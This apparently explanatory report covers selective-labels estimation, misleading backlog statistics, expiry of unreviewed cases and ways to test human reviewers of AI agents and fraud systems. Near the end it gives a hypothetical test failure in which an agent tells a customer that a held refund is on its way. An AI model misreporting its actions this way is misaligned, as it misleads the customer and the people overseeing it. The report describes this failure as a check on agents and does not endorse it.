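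Some people object to any randomness in serious decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) derives a rule that avoids it by accepting people more readily at first and becoming stricter as evidence comes in. But this means people who arrive early are judged more leniently than those who arrive later. The rule also lets harmful cases through, so it doesn't help with the intimate image.

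An organisation could instead release only the less dangerous kinds of case. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate only under certain conditions, including that every kind of case has some chance of release. If some kinds are never released, the estimate may have to be a range. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 flagged payments are too large to risk releasing, and a random sample of the other 6,000 gives an estimate of 1,200 fraudulent payments among them. The total could then be from 1,200 to 5,200, so p is between 12% and 52%. The lower figure may be enough to justify holding flagged payments in general, but it doesn't show how common fraud is among the large ones.

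When a blocked action can't be released to see what happens, the best substitute is usually to investigate a random sample of blocked cases thoroughly. Two doctors could study the full record for each blocked drug order in the sample, with more time than the pharmacist had. For an AI agent, the developer can run a refused deletion on a copy of the database and see which records it would have deleted.

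Differences between reviewers also provide some evidence, through a method Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction. Suppose cases go to reviewers at random, and the most lenient reviewer releases 90% while a stricter one releases 80%. Software removes the cases it scores as riskiest from the lenient reviewer's releases until 80% of that reviewer's original cases remain. If a smaller share of those prove harmful than of the stricter reviewer's releases, the software chose better. The method requires no extra releases, but it can't assess the 10% of cases that even the lenient reviewer stopped.

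Another approach is to fill in the missing outcomes using experts' judgment where it is consistent (De-Arteaga et al., 2018). This works if the experts are right, but HMRC staff who all relied on the same incomplete travel records could agree and still be wrong.

Qu and colleagues had a language model write a formula, based on newer risk scores, for training the fraud software on blocked payments. At a setting that caught 80% of fraud by value, about 55% of the money the new system blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50% for a system trained only on approved payments. That is a useful gain, but the test needed payments with known outcomes, so it can't confirm that the formula was right about the payments eBay had blocked.

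### Backlog figures that mislead

Besides leaving out everyone still waiting, the average time to decision for closed cases can move in the wrong direction.

*How Caseload Statistics Deceive* (Shapard, 1991), a paper from the research agency of the US federal courts, describes a court that receives 2,000 cases a year and takes 12 months on average to finish one. When 3,000 cases arrive the next year, the average for closed cases falls to ten months, although the court is no faster. The extra cases that have already closed are mostly quick ones, and the slow ones are still open. If the judges then work overtime to clear the oldest cases, the average rises, so a manager whose bonus depended on a low average would have an incentive to leave those cases open.

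English hospitals had a similar incentive. Patients were supposed to start treatment within 18 weeks, but two of the three official targets counted only those whose wait had ended. Treating someone who had already waited more than 18 weeks therefore counted against the hospital, as Keogh (2015) explained to the head of the health service in *Making waiting time standards work for patients*. The third target, introduced in 2012, counted everyone still waiting. In the year after it was announced, the number of patients who had waited more than 18 weeks fell by almost 100,000. The service kept only that target from 2015, according to NHS England's *Changes to the Referral to Treatment (RTT) operational standards and reporting arrangements* (2015).

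**Age of open cases.** The simplest correction is to report how long each open case has waited. NCSC's *Measure Four*, a standard measure for American state courts, uses this to find cases that are near or past a time limit. In one New York commercial court, open cases were 901 days old on average at the end of 2017, while those closed that year had taken 678 days, according to the law firm Schlam Stone's Commercial Division Blog. The age of open cases does not predict how long a new case will take, because slow cases stay open longer and so make up more of those open on any given day.

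A survival curve shows the share of cases still undecided after each length of time. It uses open cases as well as closed ones, because a case that has been open for two days must take more than two days to decide.

| Day of the wait | Cases known to have reached this day | Decided that day | Share still undecided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 45% |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 36% |

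After the first day, 60 cases are undecided, but 20 of them arrived only a day ago and have no day-two outcome yet, so the team calculates day two from the other 40. Three quarters of those remain undecided, so the estimated share still undecided after two days is 75% of 60%, or 45%. The team leaves out another ten cases for the same reason before calculating day three.

The 54 closed cases took 1.3 days on average, and none took more than three. The curve shows about 36% of cases take longer than three days. It assumes the newest cases will move as quickly as earlier ones did, which may be false during a surge.

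**Share decided by expiry.** Overturn rates leave out cases that expired before anyone read them. Meta's overturn rates, for example, covered only the posts that its reviewers had reached. Suppose a system flags 1,000 requests, reviewers read 400 and overturn 100, and the other 600 expire. The overturn rate is 25%. But if reviewers started with the most suspicious requests and 70% of the unread ones were harmless, 52% of all the flags were false alarms. The team should report that reviewers upheld 30% of the flags and overturned 10%, and that 60% expired. It should also review a random sample of the expired cases afterwards.

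A shortage of reviewers can make a system look more accurate. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. In the simulation, a bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which it goes through if nobody has decided. Cutting the review team from six people to three reduced the number of honest payments wrongly refused over 20 days from about 404 to 127. This happened because 77% of held payments expired unread with the smaller team, so reviewers refused fewer of them. But the share of victims' money lost rose from 12% to 32%.

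### What to record and when to worry

An organisation needs a few facts about each flagged case to calculate any of these figures.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Time of the flag, risk score and version of the flagging rule | Comparing cases before and after a change |
| Default applied and chance of random release | Weighting the results |
| When a reviewer opened the case and when they decided | Separating waiting time from reading time |
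| What ended the wait: a reviewer, the expiry rule, or the person giving up | Counting the cases that nobody judged |
| What happened during the wait, such as views, transfers or missed doses | Estimating the harm of each default |
| Later fraud reports, appeals and complaints | Checking the reviewers' decisions |

The software has to save the chance of release at the time, because a later version of the rule might give a different figure.

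Several changes in these records suggest that a default is failing:

- The oldest open cases keep getting older while the average decision time stays the same.
- Reviewers spend less time on each case as the queue grows, and rarely reject or change anything.
- More cases end because time ran out or the person gave up.
- The estimate of p moves to the other side of the cut-off.
- Reviewers overturn flags for one group much more often than for everyone else.

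None of these directly measures harm. In the Pix simulation, a rule that flagged fewer payments when the queue was long cut the share that expired from 77% to 12% for the team of three. But victims lost about the same share of their money (31% instead of 32%), partly because the other rule stopped more of the thieves' later transfers.

The organisation should decide in advance what it will do when a warning appears. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If a reviewer's load exceeds the maximum, the organisation slows the system, pauses less important AI agents or adds reviewers. A bank can't stop serving its customers while reviewers catch up, so it needs extra reviewers or a different interim default.

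### Testing the reviewers and the wait

**Planted errors.** A reviewer who approves 99% of requests may be careless, or 99% of the requests may be fine. To find out, the organisation can add requests that it knows are wrong and block them from taking effect if a reviewer approves them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft scheme for assessing AI agents, suggests this as a test of human approval. If the records show that people approve by reflex, the scheme treats the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate.

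If a company plants 50 mistaken refund requests and its reviewers refuse 45, they catch 90%, with a margin of error of about eight points. The company should also plant some unusual but legitimate requests, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every error. Real past mistakes make better tests than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. Reid and colleagues also suggest having people re-examine old cases with plenty of time, then comparing their answers with reviewers' decisions under a normal workload. The difference is a rough measure of how much the workload harms the decisions.

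Before launch, the organisation can simulate a surge by replaying past cases at several times the normal rate with some reviewers absent. It should check how many cases expire, whether anyone gets a warning, and whether rules that depend on queue length work as intended. When Zeimarani and colleagues simulated five times the usual amount of fraud, the rule meant to flag fewer payments under load reached the limit of its settings and could not become more selective. Of the payments it held, 56% expired, a problem that the ordinary runs would not have revealed.

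The test should also include ordinary busy hours. In the same simulation, 52% of held payments expired when staff were spread evenly over the day, but only 2% expired when the same number of staff hours were scheduled to match arrivals. These figures depend on assumptions about reviewers' speed and accuracy, so a bank would need to use its own estimates.

An evaluation should also repeat the test with different random traffic. In the first ten simulations by Zeimarani and colleagues, the queue-based rule appeared to lose less money than the fixed rule with a team of four. They then decided what result would confirm this and ran ten more simulations, which did not confirm it.

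Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring whether an agent preserves the state of its task when it hands over to a person, and what it does before that person responds. A company could test this by flagging an £80 refund for review and leaving the request unanswered for an hour. It would copy the relevant records at the start and compare them with the records at the end. No money should have moved, and the customer should still be able to use the account. After approval, the system should pay exactly one refund, even if two managers approve it. The company should also read every message the system sent during that hour. If the system told the customer that the refund was on its way, it would fail the test, even if it had held the money.
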